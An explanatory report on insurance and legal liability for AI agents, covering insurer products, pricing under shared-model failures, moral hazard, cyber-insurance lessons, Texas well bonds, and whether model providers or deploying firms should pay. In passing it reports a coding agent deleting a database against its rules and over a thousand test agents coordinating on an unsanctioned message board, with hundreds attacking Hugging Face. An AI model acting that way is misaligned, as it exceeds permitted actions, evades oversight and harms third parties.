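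AIUC and Testudo take opposite approaches to checking their customers. AIUC wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, and ties its insurance to an audit against it. The company launched with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Testudo advertises that its policy needs no invasive or time-consuming audit. This is convenient for a clinic, but the insurer learns less about whether the clinic's agent can delete records.

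Testudo's policy covers a third party's financial loss from negligent acts, errors or misstatements "arising from AI outputs", as well as injury, property damage and leaked data. Its coverage includes the kind of loss that general liability insurance leaves out. However, a deletion may not count as an "output", so customers should clarify this before buying. Testudo also refuses to insure firms that adapt a general model into a specific product, so it might insure the clinic but not its scheduling-software vendor.

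Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI failure and misuse with 26 insurance products and exclusions. By their count, AIUC covers 44 of the 55, Armilla 30 and Testudo 22, while one Berkley exclusion rules out 39. They relied on public descriptions and counted a danger as covered if a product page named it. They accept that the actual contracts would cover far fewer, so the totals are upper limits.

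How a policy counts claims can matter as much as which errors it lists. Suppose the clinic pays the first $1,000 of each claim, and its agent costs 400 patients $150 each. If each patient's loss is a separate claim, the insurer pays nothing. If the cancellations count as one event, the loss is $60,000 and the insurer pays $59,000. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies should specify in advance which errors count as one event.

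Premiums for these policies are not generally public. Trout and colleagues call the products expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits far below what the largest companies will need. A $50 million limit would still be ample for the clinic. According to Xu and colleagues, there is also no body of settled claims, so buyers cannot yet see how readily these insurers pay.

### Why the price is hard to set

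A premium has to cover the claims an insurer expects, plus the cost of keeping money ready for bad years. Car insurers can estimate both from millions of past accidents. An insurer with 100 policies for AI agents would average two accidents a year if each firm's annual risk is 2%, and four if it is 4%. But even at 2%, chance alone produces four or more accidents about one year in seven. An insurer in a small new market therefore cannot tell from one year of claims whether it is charging half of what it should.

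Waiting for more data helps insurers less than usual because the agents keep changing. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months. A policy sold in January may cover an agent with a new model and wider permissions by December. Lawsuits take even longer, and Mobley, who sued Workday in 2023, has no verdict. An insurer that waited for such cases to end would learn about losses from software several generations old.

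The average accident rate can also mislead. AIUC's analysis of public data suggests that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, although Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for firm conclusions. Over the same period, the worst incidents went from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. Safer agents could therefore cost an insurer more if they do more important work. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports the broker Lockton's warning that agents that carry out transactions by themselves may need different pricing, because human checks become less effective.

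Insurers also have trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some underwriters are too optimistic.

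### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each to a firm with a 2% risk each year of owing $1 million. It expects 20 claims a year, or $20 million. If the accidents are independent, good and bad luck mostly cancel out, and total claims exceed $35 million less than once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model. Once in 100 years, on average, a faulty update makes half of them fail. In other years the accidents are independent and slightly rarer, so each firm's overall risk is still 2%.

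To compare premiums, we assume that the insurer must be able to survive losses so large that they are expected only one year in 200, the standard in EU law, and that its investors want a 10% annual return on the money they set aside to cover such losses. We leave out administrative costs.

| | Independent policies | Policies that share a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $20 million | $20 million |
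| Claims in an ordinary year | About $20 million | About $15 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | About $32 million | About $500 million |
| Money set aside beyond average claims | $12 million | $480 million |
| Premium per policy | $21,200 | $68,000 |

The shared model more than triples the premium, even though average claims are the same. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10% more for cover against generative AI risks, but presumably far fewer would pay 220% more.

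Selling more policies does not solve this. Xu and colleagues prove that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim does not fall to zero but approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

where q is the chance of the shared fault, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims per policy with and without it. In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about $48,000 per policy, however many policies the insurer sells. For 100,000 independent policies it would be about $440.

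The assumption that half of all agents fail together is deliberately severe. Agents that run on the same model have different permissions, data and backups, and a blank "confirmed" field would confuse only the clinics that bought the same scheduling product. Still, Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. They also estimate that one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that an executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

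An insurer can make the policy affordable again by excluding failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. In the example, this would cut the premium to about $16,200. But in the year of the faulty update, 500 firms would owe $500 million with no insurance to cover it, and the many victims of firms with few assets would recover little.

Such an exclusion would also cause disputes in ordinary years. The clinic's insurer could blame the model for misreading a blank field, while the clinic could blame its own settings, which the policy covers. Trout and colleagues concede that it is often impossible to tell a model error from a settings error without good logs. For the largest shared losses, they propose other arrangements, including a government backstop and an insurer owned jointly by AI developers.

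### Pricing an agent from its logs

Xu and colleagues try to price agents without waiting for claims. Their method starts from the log of what an agent did in one task for one customer, and uses fixed rules to score each action:

r = α(w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

Here α measures how hard the action is to reverse, β how much it could affect, γ how uncertain it is, δ when it happens in the task, and ε how clearly any harm could be traced to the agent from the log. The function σ converts β to a number between 0 and 1, and the weights w depend on the type of work. Because α multiplies everything else, reading a file scores zero, while a permanent deletion can score highly. The method then combines the average score with the scores of the worst actions, converts the result into a probability of failure, and multiplies this by the likely insured loss.

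In one example, an agent repairs a date error in ten steps, one of which changes a live database without a trial run. That step scores 0.621 and accounts for nearly all the risk. The formula gives a 22.1% chance of failure. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and a charge for unusually bad outcomes brings the premium to $12,324. Hardly any firm would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one task. A firm would do better to stop the agent before that step and require a trial run.

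Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real logs from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for all customers missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average, while prices based on logs missed it by $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Those customers would leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price for the riskier ones who stayed.

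On the real logs, better prices alone prevented no losses. The method also calls for a review or similar control when the expected saving exceeds its cost. Intervening in 18.8% of tasks cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Using a panel of AI reviewers instead achieved about the same reduction but required intervening almost three times as often.

The simulated result is less impressive than it looks because the simulation generates each log from a hidden probability of failure, so a formula applied to the log can recover much of that probability by design. On 5,000 real logs, the score ranked a failed task above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dollar figures come from scenarios, and the 72% depends on an assumption about how much loss each intervention prevents. An expert accepted 295 of 300 proposed labels unchanged, but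 saw them before judging, which makes agreement more likely.

Without reinsurance or other capital, the simulated insurer's premiums covered claims and administration in only 79.8% of periods, even with accurate prices and a heavy charge for bad outcomes. Xu and colleagues limit the method to agents with a fixed role and restricted permissions. They do not consider a general-purpose agent insurable in this way, because its past tasks are a poor guide to its next one.

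Another weakness of the method for third parties is that it measures the stakes mainly by the assets of the agent's own user, which average $12,000 for a customer-support business in the simulation. A table of bookings may be worth little to the firm that stores it, so the risk of an agent deleting it could barely raise the calculated premium, even if the deletion could strand hundreds of drivers. An insurer covering the firm's liability would have to add the drivers' losses, but only the part the law makes the firm pay.

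## Does insurance make firms more careful or less?

When an insurer pays for a firm's accidents, the firm has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. But accidents also cost the insurer money, so it has a reason to make the firm more careful. Insurance makes third parties safer only if the insurer does this well.

### The same cover at two prices

If a firm has only $200,000 in assets and courts would hold it liable for the whole $1,000,000 harm in the worked example, it can lose no more than $200,000 without insurance. Its s is therefore 0.2, so it spends nothing on safeguards and the risk of an accident stays at 10%.

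Now suppose the law makes the firm buy $1,000,000 of cover, and the insurer charges every such firm the same premium. The insurer must charge $100,000 to break even. The firm still spends nothing on safeguards, because testing its agent would not lower its premium. Victims now receive full compensation, but accidents are as common as before.

Finally, suppose the insurer can see the firm's safeguards and sets the premium equal to the claims it expects, p(x) × $1,000,000. The firm's total cost becomes x + p(x)H, which is also the sum that is best for society to minimise. The firm spends $32,200 on safeguards, which cuts the risk to 2% and the premium to $20,000.

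| Firm | Insurance | Spends on safeguards | Risk | Victims' expected uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 in assets | None | Nothing | 10% | $80,000 |
| $200,000 in assets | Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | 10% | $0 |
| $200,000 in assets | Full cover, premium follows risk | $32,200 | 2% | $0 |
| Over $1,000,000 in assets | None | $32,200 | 2% | $0 |
| Over $1,000,000 in assets | Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | 10% | $0 |

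The last two rows show moral hazard at its worst. A firm that could pay for its accidents would take full care without insurance and none with a flat premium. A premium that varies with risk would only bring the firm back to the $32,200 it would have spent without insurance. Insurance can make firms more careful only if something, such as a lack of assets, was already making them careless.

Real insurers see only some of a firm's safeguards. If the premium falls by only 30 cents for each dollar of expected harm the firm prevents, the firm acts as if s were 0.3 and spends $8,100. If the premium falls by 20 cents or less, the firm spends nothing.

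Weak liability has the same effect, because an insurer charges only for what its customer might legally owe. If victims recover 30% of their losses, even a perfectly accurate premium leads the firm to spend just $8,100. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a Californian policy report, makes this point against the idea that insurance alone can make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

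### How insurers fight moral hazard

A deductible leaves the firm to pay the first part of any loss. With a $500,000 deductible, a wealthy firm would spend $18,300 on safeguards even if its premium were flat. The firm with $200,000 still wouldn't spend anything on safeguards, because it can't pay more than it has, and a possible loss of $200,000 is too small to justify the expense.

Insurers can also raise a firm's premium after an accident. If the increases would add up to $300,000, an accident would cost the firm that much, unless it plans to close down instead of paying. However, a careless firm in the worked example has an accident only about once in ten years, so insurers can learn little from past claims about how careful it is now.

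Insurers learn more through inspections and monitoring. Trout describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

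An insurer can instead make a safeguard a condition of cover. It might insure the clinic only if a person approves every deletion the booking agent proposes. If the clinic breaks the condition, the insurer may refuse to pay, but a refusal can hurt the patients more than the clinic.

Refusing to sell a firm insurance is most effective at making it careful when the firm must have insurance to operate. If insurance is voluntary, a clinic that is refused it can still use its AI agent, and patients harmed by the agent can claim only against the clinic's assets. CSIS describes American insurers as "regulating by withdrawal", because they exclude AI risks instead of setting standards that firms could meet to get cover.

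### When should insurance reduce harm?

Supporters of insurance think insurers can often supervise firms better than governments can. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argue in an article for the Cato Institute that regulators generally know no more than anyone else and don't earn more for performing well, while an insurer that misjudges its customers loses money.

Trout proposes a two-step test for when insurance makes firms more careful. The first step is to look for anything that would make firms take too little care without insurance, such as a lack of assets, a race for customers, the hope of a government rescue or overconfident founders. The second is to ask whether insurers would correct the problem, which depends on the customers, the risk, the type of insurer and the competition between insurers.

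Trout finds that insurance is most promising for rare disasters that harm outsiders. Customers don't punish firms for such harms, and managers tend to ignore unlikely events. An insurer that could face a huge claim has to study the risk in advance rather than learn from accidents. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million.

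Trout cites studies of pollution insurance that fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led firms to pollute more, and at best reduced it slightly. Insurance against serious accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

Trout applies the test to the companies that make the most powerful AI models and compares two possible laws. The worse one would require many developers and deploying firms to buy around $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would spread their efforts thinly, might charge too little to win customers, and would exclude the disasters that matter most if the law let them. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would do little to change the parent company's behaviour.

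The better law would make only a few leading developers buy cover, for specified catastrophes, with limits of $2 billion or more, and would ban them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Trout expects that ordinary insurers would refuse to sell policies much above $500 million, so either the developers would have to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or the government would force insurers to cover the risk jointly. Trout prefers a mutual because its owners gain directly from safety research that prevents claims.

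By this reasoning, a law that made clinics and small software companies insure their agents would prevent few accidents. Trout is optimistic about insurance against catastrophes at a handful of model providers. A booking agent that cancels 400 appointments causes the kind of small loss that insurers cover with a standard policy and few checks.

Trout's employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance, although other organisations funded the research. The proposal is not an obvious sales pitch, since AIUC's policies stop at $50 million. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, is closer to one. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and the article credits insurance with solving Philadelphia's fire crisis in Benjamin Franklin's time.

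A more serious limit is that the framework relies mainly on economic theory and doesn't estimate how much harm insurers would prevent. Trout also warns that a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer that no developer improves its safeguards. Under negligence, courts often judge a firm by what similar firms do. If the insurer persuades one developer to adopt a better safeguard, the others may look careless, and the insurer will have to pay when they lose in court. Strict liability removes this problem because the insurer pays whether or not the developers were careless.

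Trout discusses two objections by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. The first is that a deductible is a part of the loss that the firm has not insured, so it is not a tool of insurance. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a great deal. The second is that competing insurers gain little from making customers safer. If an insurer pays engineers to improve the clinic's agent, a rival that hasn't paid for the work can then offer the clinic a lower premium. This objection is strong for small firms' policies, where customers can easily switch.

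### What cyber insurance failed to do

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. The department hoped insurers would encourage good computer security the way fire insurers had encouraged smoke detectors and sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers sold more policies and covered more kinds of attack, but did little to make their customers' systems safer.

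They blame the way insurers assess customers. Most insurers rely on long questionnaires that ask, for example, whether a company encrypts its data or requires a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). A company can truthfully answer yes even if it encrypts its data badly or leaves some old accounts unprotected. Because insurers know this, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays the same as before.

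A questionnaire would probably have missed the danger at PocketOS too. The company could have answered that it had backups and had forbidden its coding agent to run destructive commands. Neither answer would have revealed how much the agent's token allowed it to do.

Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) adds that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their checks light. Insurers also supply lawyers to oversee the investigation of an attack, and these lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, because victims could use the record in court. Leaving this out can reduce what insurers pay, but it also stops them from learning which safeguards work. If AI insurers do the same, a victim of an agent's error will find it harder to prove that the firm was careless.

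Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced their risks fairly well overall. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, the industry's claims came to 32.4% of its premiums, below the 40% to 60% that insurers usually aim for. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021. Schwarcz and Wolff attribute this to a surge in ransomware that insurers had failed to predict, while Trout blames the pandemic.

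This disagreement is mostly about whether insurers can stay in business. An insurer can charge the right total while charging careful and careless firms the same, as in the worked example, where the flat premium is correct on average. Trout accepts that good overall results are weak evidence of how well insurers price individual customers.

Trout argues that crude premiums can still help by discouraging firms from using risky systems too much. Without insurance, the firm with $200,000 expects to pay $20,000 a year for accidents, so it will use an agent worth $40,000 to it. A flat premium of $100,000 would stop it, but would also stop a firm from using an agent worth $70,000, even though that agent would cost society only $52,200 with good safeguards. And if the insurer looks only at revenue and industry, as many cyber insurers do, the clinic will pay the same premium with or without an agent,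 so the premium won't discourage it from using one.

Conditions of cover have a somewhat better record. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes require it but doubt that insurers can ensure customers use it properly.

AI agents may be easier to check in one respect. An insurer would struggle to judge whether a model will misread a blank field, but it could quickly test whether the clinic's agent can delete records. The insurer would need to keep checking, though, because the clinic could grant that permission the day after the test.

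Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require audits, safety tests and reports of AI incidents. In cybersecurity, the United States waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks, twenty years after California passed its first data breach law. Incident reports would also give insurers the data they lack, so governments don't have to choose between reporting rules and insurance.

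### Texas oil wells

The closest evidence on compulsory insurance comes from the oil and gas industry. A bankrupt producer can leave its wells unplugged, and the state then has to pay to plug them. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made it much harder for producers to operate without a financial guarantee. Previously, according to a bill analysis by the Texas Legislature, a producer could avoid getting the required bond by paying a fee of 3% of the bond's value or by pledging personal property. The new law raised the fee to 12.5% and ended the property option.

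Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing the output of producers already under it with that of similar producers still waiting, in the same month. Texas had phased the rule in, requiring each producer to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The regulator assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose to comply late.

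The results below come from the online appendix to “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow.” A blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving the industry | From 16.5% the year before to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving the industry | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of producers | Down about 5% |
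| Abandoned wells per lease, among producers that left | Down 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts | Down 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

The small drillers changed most, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), a summary of the study, reports that large drillers' violations hardly changed, and that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry. Larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Much of the improvement therefore came from careless firms leaving, as well as from firms becoming more careful.

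The figures for violations and blowouts compare the years before and after the law passed, so something other than the law could have contributed to the changes. Boomhower found no other Texas rule change likely to explain them. The comparison with Louisiana also helps rule out other causes, but its margin of error runs from a very small fall in blowouts to a nearly complete one.

The law did not strictly require insurance. Producers could provide a letter of credit or a cash deposit instead of a bond, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator. Even a bond differs from insurance, because the issuer can recover what it pays from the producer. *What New Mexicos Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, says that most issuers demand collateral worth 50% to 100% of the bond. The study is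 therefore better evidence for making firms put their own money at stake than for insurance with risk-based premiums, although bond issuers did consider a driller's safety record when setting prices.

Some careful producers may have left too. In 2003, supporters of a bill to change the rules said many small producers could not get bonds at a reasonable price, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

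The law did not solve the problem for good, either. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) puts the state's bill for abandoned wells at a record $202 million. A study co-written by Boomhower and described in NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* found that wells are less likely to be plugged after a transfer to a smaller firm. Plugging a typical well costs $22,000 to $180,000, and the guarantees states require are often too small to make firms do it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. An AI company could similarly move its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with few assets.

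The Texan results are a good reason to expect small software companies to change their behaviour if they have more to lose, but the effect is unlikely to be the same size. Texas knew where the wells were and who operated them, and it could refuse to renew a licence. No comparable register or licence exists for AI agents. The cost of plugging a well is also fairly predictable, and the well stays where it is until somebody inspects it, whereas an agent's mistake can cost almost any amount and its victims may never learn what caused the harm.

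### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets?

Poorly funded firms have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. In the worked example, the firm with $200,000 expects to lose $20,000 a year to accidents if it stays uninsured. Even with the best possible policy, it would pay $52,200 for safeguards and premiums. It will buy the policy only if the law or a customer requires it.

Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*. They compare the insurance to compulsory car insurance, which guarantees at least some money for people hurt on the road. Three of them work for a Japanese insurance group that would presumably sell such policies, but the comparison is reasonable when it comes to compensation.

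Compulsory insurance is harder to enforce for agents than for cars. Police can stop an uninsured car, but nobody outside the clinic can easily tell that it uses an agent. A regulator that already licenses clinics could ask for proof of insurance. PocketOS needed no comparable licence, so the first person to discover that such a company was uninsured might be a victim. Compulsory insurance also lets insurers decide who may use an agent. If they all refused to cover a particular use, the law would in effect ban that use, however safe it was.

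The main alternative is to require a minimum level of assets. If every firm that used the agent had to hold $1,000,000, each would spend the full $32,200 on safeguards, and no insurer would have to check anything. But the firm with $200,000 could not use an agent at all, even one worth $100,000 a year to it. A minimum of $500,000 would exclude fewer firms, but those with just enough assets would spend only $18,300 on safeguards.

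Trout summarises research suggesting that minimum assets may work better if the firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance if it mainly controls how large the harm is. As with a liability cap, a firm with $500,000 would gain nothing from backups that halved a $1,000,000 harm, because it would lose everything either way. The backups would save an insurer $500,000 per accident, so the insurer has good reason to offer a discount for them.

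Many of the best safeguards for agents, such as backups and delayed deletion, limit the size of the harm and are among the easiest for an insurer to check. This favours compulsory insurance over minimum asset requirements for software agents, provided that insurers do check them.

### Paying the victim first

Even a fully insured firm pays nothing to a victim who cannot prove fault or doesn't think a claim is worth the trouble. Some schemes deal with this by having the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a person hurt by an insured car while it was driving itself can claim from the car's insurer without proving who made the mistake. The insurer can then pursue the manufacturer or anyone else responsible.

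A similar scheme for AI agents would help with small losses in particular. None of the clinic's 400 patients would hire a lawyer over $150, but an insurer that had paid them all would have a $60,000 claim against the scheduling-software company. The insurer would also have lawyers and could require access to the agent's logs as a condition of cover.

The scheme could also lead firms to spend more on safeguards. If it let victims recover 90% of the harm instead of 30%, a firm whose premium followed its risk would increase its safeguard spending from $8,100 to about $30,100. A firm with a flat premium would spend nothing in either case.

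The insurer could have difficulty recovering the money from the vendor, because an insurer that takes over a customer's claim normally gets only the rights the customer had. If the vendor's contract caps its liability to the clinic at $60,000, an insurer that paid out $1,000,000 could recover at most $60,000 under the contract. It would have to cover the rest from premiums, unless the law gave it a separate claim against the vendor.

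The British Act covers death, injury and property damage, so a scheme copied from it would not help the florist. A legislature could add small fixed payments for lost time or business. It would then have to decide where liability stops, and the difficulty of drawing that line led the California Supreme Court to reject the claims of businesses near Aliso Canyon.

Easier compensation might also make firms careless. The evidence from car insurance is mixed. Trout reports that comparisons of American states have found no conclusive evidence that accidents increase when drivers' insurers pay regardless of fault, but also cites a study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. Insured drivers still have a reason to be careful because they can be hurt in their own accidents, but a firm whose agent harms only outsiders lacks that reason.

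Pay-first insurance also fails if nobody knows whose agent did the damage. A compensation fund could pay in such cases. The United States has one for oil spills, funded mostly by a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout warns that such funds create the worst moral hazard, because careful and careless companies pay the same tax, and considers them reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A similar fund for AI could have paid Hugging Face's investigators during the days when the attacker was unknown, but a flat tax would have given OpenAI no extra reason to isolate its tests.

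## Who should pay, the model's maker or the firm that deploys it?

Insurance can pay victims, but it doesn't settle which company should bear the cost in the end. Economists usually want the cost to fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. With an AI agent, several companies can each prevent part of the harm.

### What each company can prevent

A model provider shapes the model's tendencies, such as whether it asks a person or guesses when a field is blank, and whether it follows a written rule against deleting data. Better training improves the model's behavior at every firm that uses it.

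The clinic keeps the backups and decides what the agent may change, when a person must approve its actions, and how many diaries it runs. The provider sees little of this. The scheduling-software company can do some of what the clinic and the provider each do, for example by building a confirmation step into its product.

Often either company could have prevented the accident on its own. At PocketOS, the database would not have been deleted if the model had followed its rules, or if the token it used had not allowed deletion. So each company can truthfully blame the other. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as saying it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do.

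The attack on Hugging Face is a simpler case because OpenAI was responsible for both things one could blame, the models' behaviour and the badly isolated test. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluator METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

When the companies are separate, a court could split the damages between them. But if the deploying firm and the provider each pay half of the $1,000,000 in the worked example, the firm acts as if s were 0.5 and spends $18,300 on safeguards instead of $32,200, even though victims receive full compensation. The two companies could avoid this by agreeing in advance on which safeguards each will provide, if each can see what the other does.

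### One provider and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The AI model makes the firms' work cheaper but sometimes causes accidents, which cost the firms money through penalties or a damaged reputation. The provider does not pay directly for accidents. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

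The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then negotiates its own fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety training the provider does and k is the amount the firm adds. b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and a covers all other costs. A higher β means accidents fall faster as training increases. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general training suits a travel agency less well than training on the agency's own data.

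Each firm tops up the provider's training to a target level, and adds nothing if the provider has already reached it. Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry. With five firms that sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, the target under Tsoy's formulas is about 53% above the industry's best level. With ten firms, the target is twice the industry's best level. However, more rivals mean smaller profits, so each firm may invest less.

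The provider, by contrast, has too little incentive to make its model safer, because its fees capture only part of what the added safety is worth to the firms. With equal bargaining power between the two sides, a flat subscription and ρ = 0.5, the provider does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each bargains separately, after the provider has finished its training.

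As long as the firms are topping up safety to their target, they make up for this shortfall, but at a higher cost. The final product is less safe if the provider should have gone beyond that target. This is most likely when the provider has many customers, because each improvement then helps more firms.

### Harm outside the market

In Tsoy's model, "too much" safety means more than is best for the companies' profits, or for a broader measure called market welfare. Market welfare adds consumers' benefit from what they buy, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to them, and it leaves out bystanders entirely. So the finding that competing firms invest generously in safety doesn't show that bystanders are protected.

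In an appendix that adds harm to consumers, more safety training has two opposing effects. It makes each sale less harmful, which is a reason to do more of it. But it also lowers the firms' costs, so they sell more, which again raises the problem of activity levels because some accidents will happen however good the training is. The best level of investment goes up if training can remove most of the harm, but it can go down if most of the harm is unavoidable, because less training keeps costs higher and sales lower.

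The formulas in that appendix also show how much a low s matters. By the market-welfare measure, the ten firms above invest about 3% more than the best level. But if they pay for only 30% of the harm, and enough training could remove nearly all of it, they invest about 41% too little once we count the other 70%. Competition can't replace making firms pay for the harm, because they compete to reduce only the costs they bear.

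### Does it matter which company the law charges?

In a second appendix, Tsoy makes the provider liable too. If a regulator only moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees by the same amount, and neither profits nor investment in safety changes. If the liability is new, it gives both sides more reason to invest, but it also lowers their profits, which weakens that reason because a smaller business gains less from each improvement. The first effect outweighs the second when training can prevent most accidents.

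The finding that it makes no difference whether the provider or the firm is liable relies on an extra assumption in this version of the model, that the two negotiate over the firm's own safety spending as well as the fee. A provider that had to pay for the clinic's deleted records could then insist on backups, though in practice it would need to check that the clinic had them.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes that such checks are impossible and finds that the choice matters a great deal. Its model has an AI developer and an expert, such as a doctor who must decide between surgery and an established drug. Surgery harms the patient if a hidden condition is bad. The doctor can buy an AI recommendation and pay to check it, though checks sometimes miss errors. The developer can make the AI more accurate, but the doctor can't see how much the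 developer has spent on accuracy.

If the doctor is liable, the doctor makes the best choices about when to operate and when to check. But the developer then has no reason to improve the AI, because nobody can see what it spends on improvements and only the fear of liability would make it spend. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the doctor checks less and may use the AI partly to pass on the blame. But developer liability can instead make the doctor use the AI less, because a doctor who expects to check carelessly, and who would still lose reputation if the patient were harmed, may prefer to avoid the AI.

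De Chiara and colleagues favour making the expert pay only where human checking is essential and the expert would otherwise neglect it. They favour making the developer pay once the technology is accurate enough not to need checking. Until then, a better model can be dangerous because people may stop checking it too early. If people become better at catching errors, the developer may put less effort into avoiding them.

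They also consider making the developer liable unless the expert failed to check. This keeps both sides careful in more situations, but a court has to find out whether the expert checked. That may be easier with an AI agent than with a doctor, because a log can show whether a person approved the 400 cancellations, though it is weaker evidence of whether the person read them.

This model of liability fits agents imperfectly because the doctor makes the final decision, whereas the clinic's agent acted over a weekend with nobody watching. The nearest equivalent to the doctor's decision is a rule that a person must approve large changes. This supports keeping the deploying firm liable for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, but making the provider pay for a misread sentence in a routine email, which no clinic would pay someone to check.

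The deploying firm's ability to pay also matters. De Chiara and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hay and Spier (2005) of products whose users hurt other people. If users can pay for the harm and can see how safe each product is, making only the users liable works perfectly, because they will pay more for safer products. If users can't pay in full, it may be better to charge the manufacturer for the shortfall. Under that rule, if a deploying firm owes $1,000,000 but has only $200,000, the model's provider would owe the remaining $800,000. Providers would then have a reason to ask small customers for proof of insurance, and perhaps to turn some of them away.

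### Strict liability or negligence?

Choosing whom to charge leaves open whether that company should pay for every accident or only for careless ones. In the worked example, a firm under strict liability minimises

x + 100,000 · s · e^(−x/20,000)

where x is what it spends on safeguards and 100,000 is the expected harm in dollars if it spends nothing. When s is above 0.2, the lowest point is at x = 20,000 · ln(5s), and the firm's total expected cost there is 20,000 · (1 + ln(5s)). Since ln(5s) is below ln 5 whenever s is below 1, the firm always spends less than the best amount, 20,000 · ln 5, or about $32,200.

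Under negligence, a firm that spends $32,200 owes nothing if an accident happens. A firm that spends less still expects to pay the share s of the harm, so the best it can do is the same as under strict liability. It therefore takes full care if

20,000 · ln 5 < 20,000 · (1 + ln(5s))

Because ln(5s) = ln 5 + ln s, the condition reduces to ln s > −1, or s > 1/e, which is about 0.37. Doubling the harm would raise the required spending but would not change this threshold, which depends on the shape of p(x).

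| Share of harm paid (s) | Safeguards under strict liability | Victims' expected uncompensated losses | Safeguards under negligence, clear standard | Victims' expected uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32,200 | $0 | $32,200 | $20,000 |
| 0.75 | $26,400 | $6,700 | $32,200 | $20,000 |
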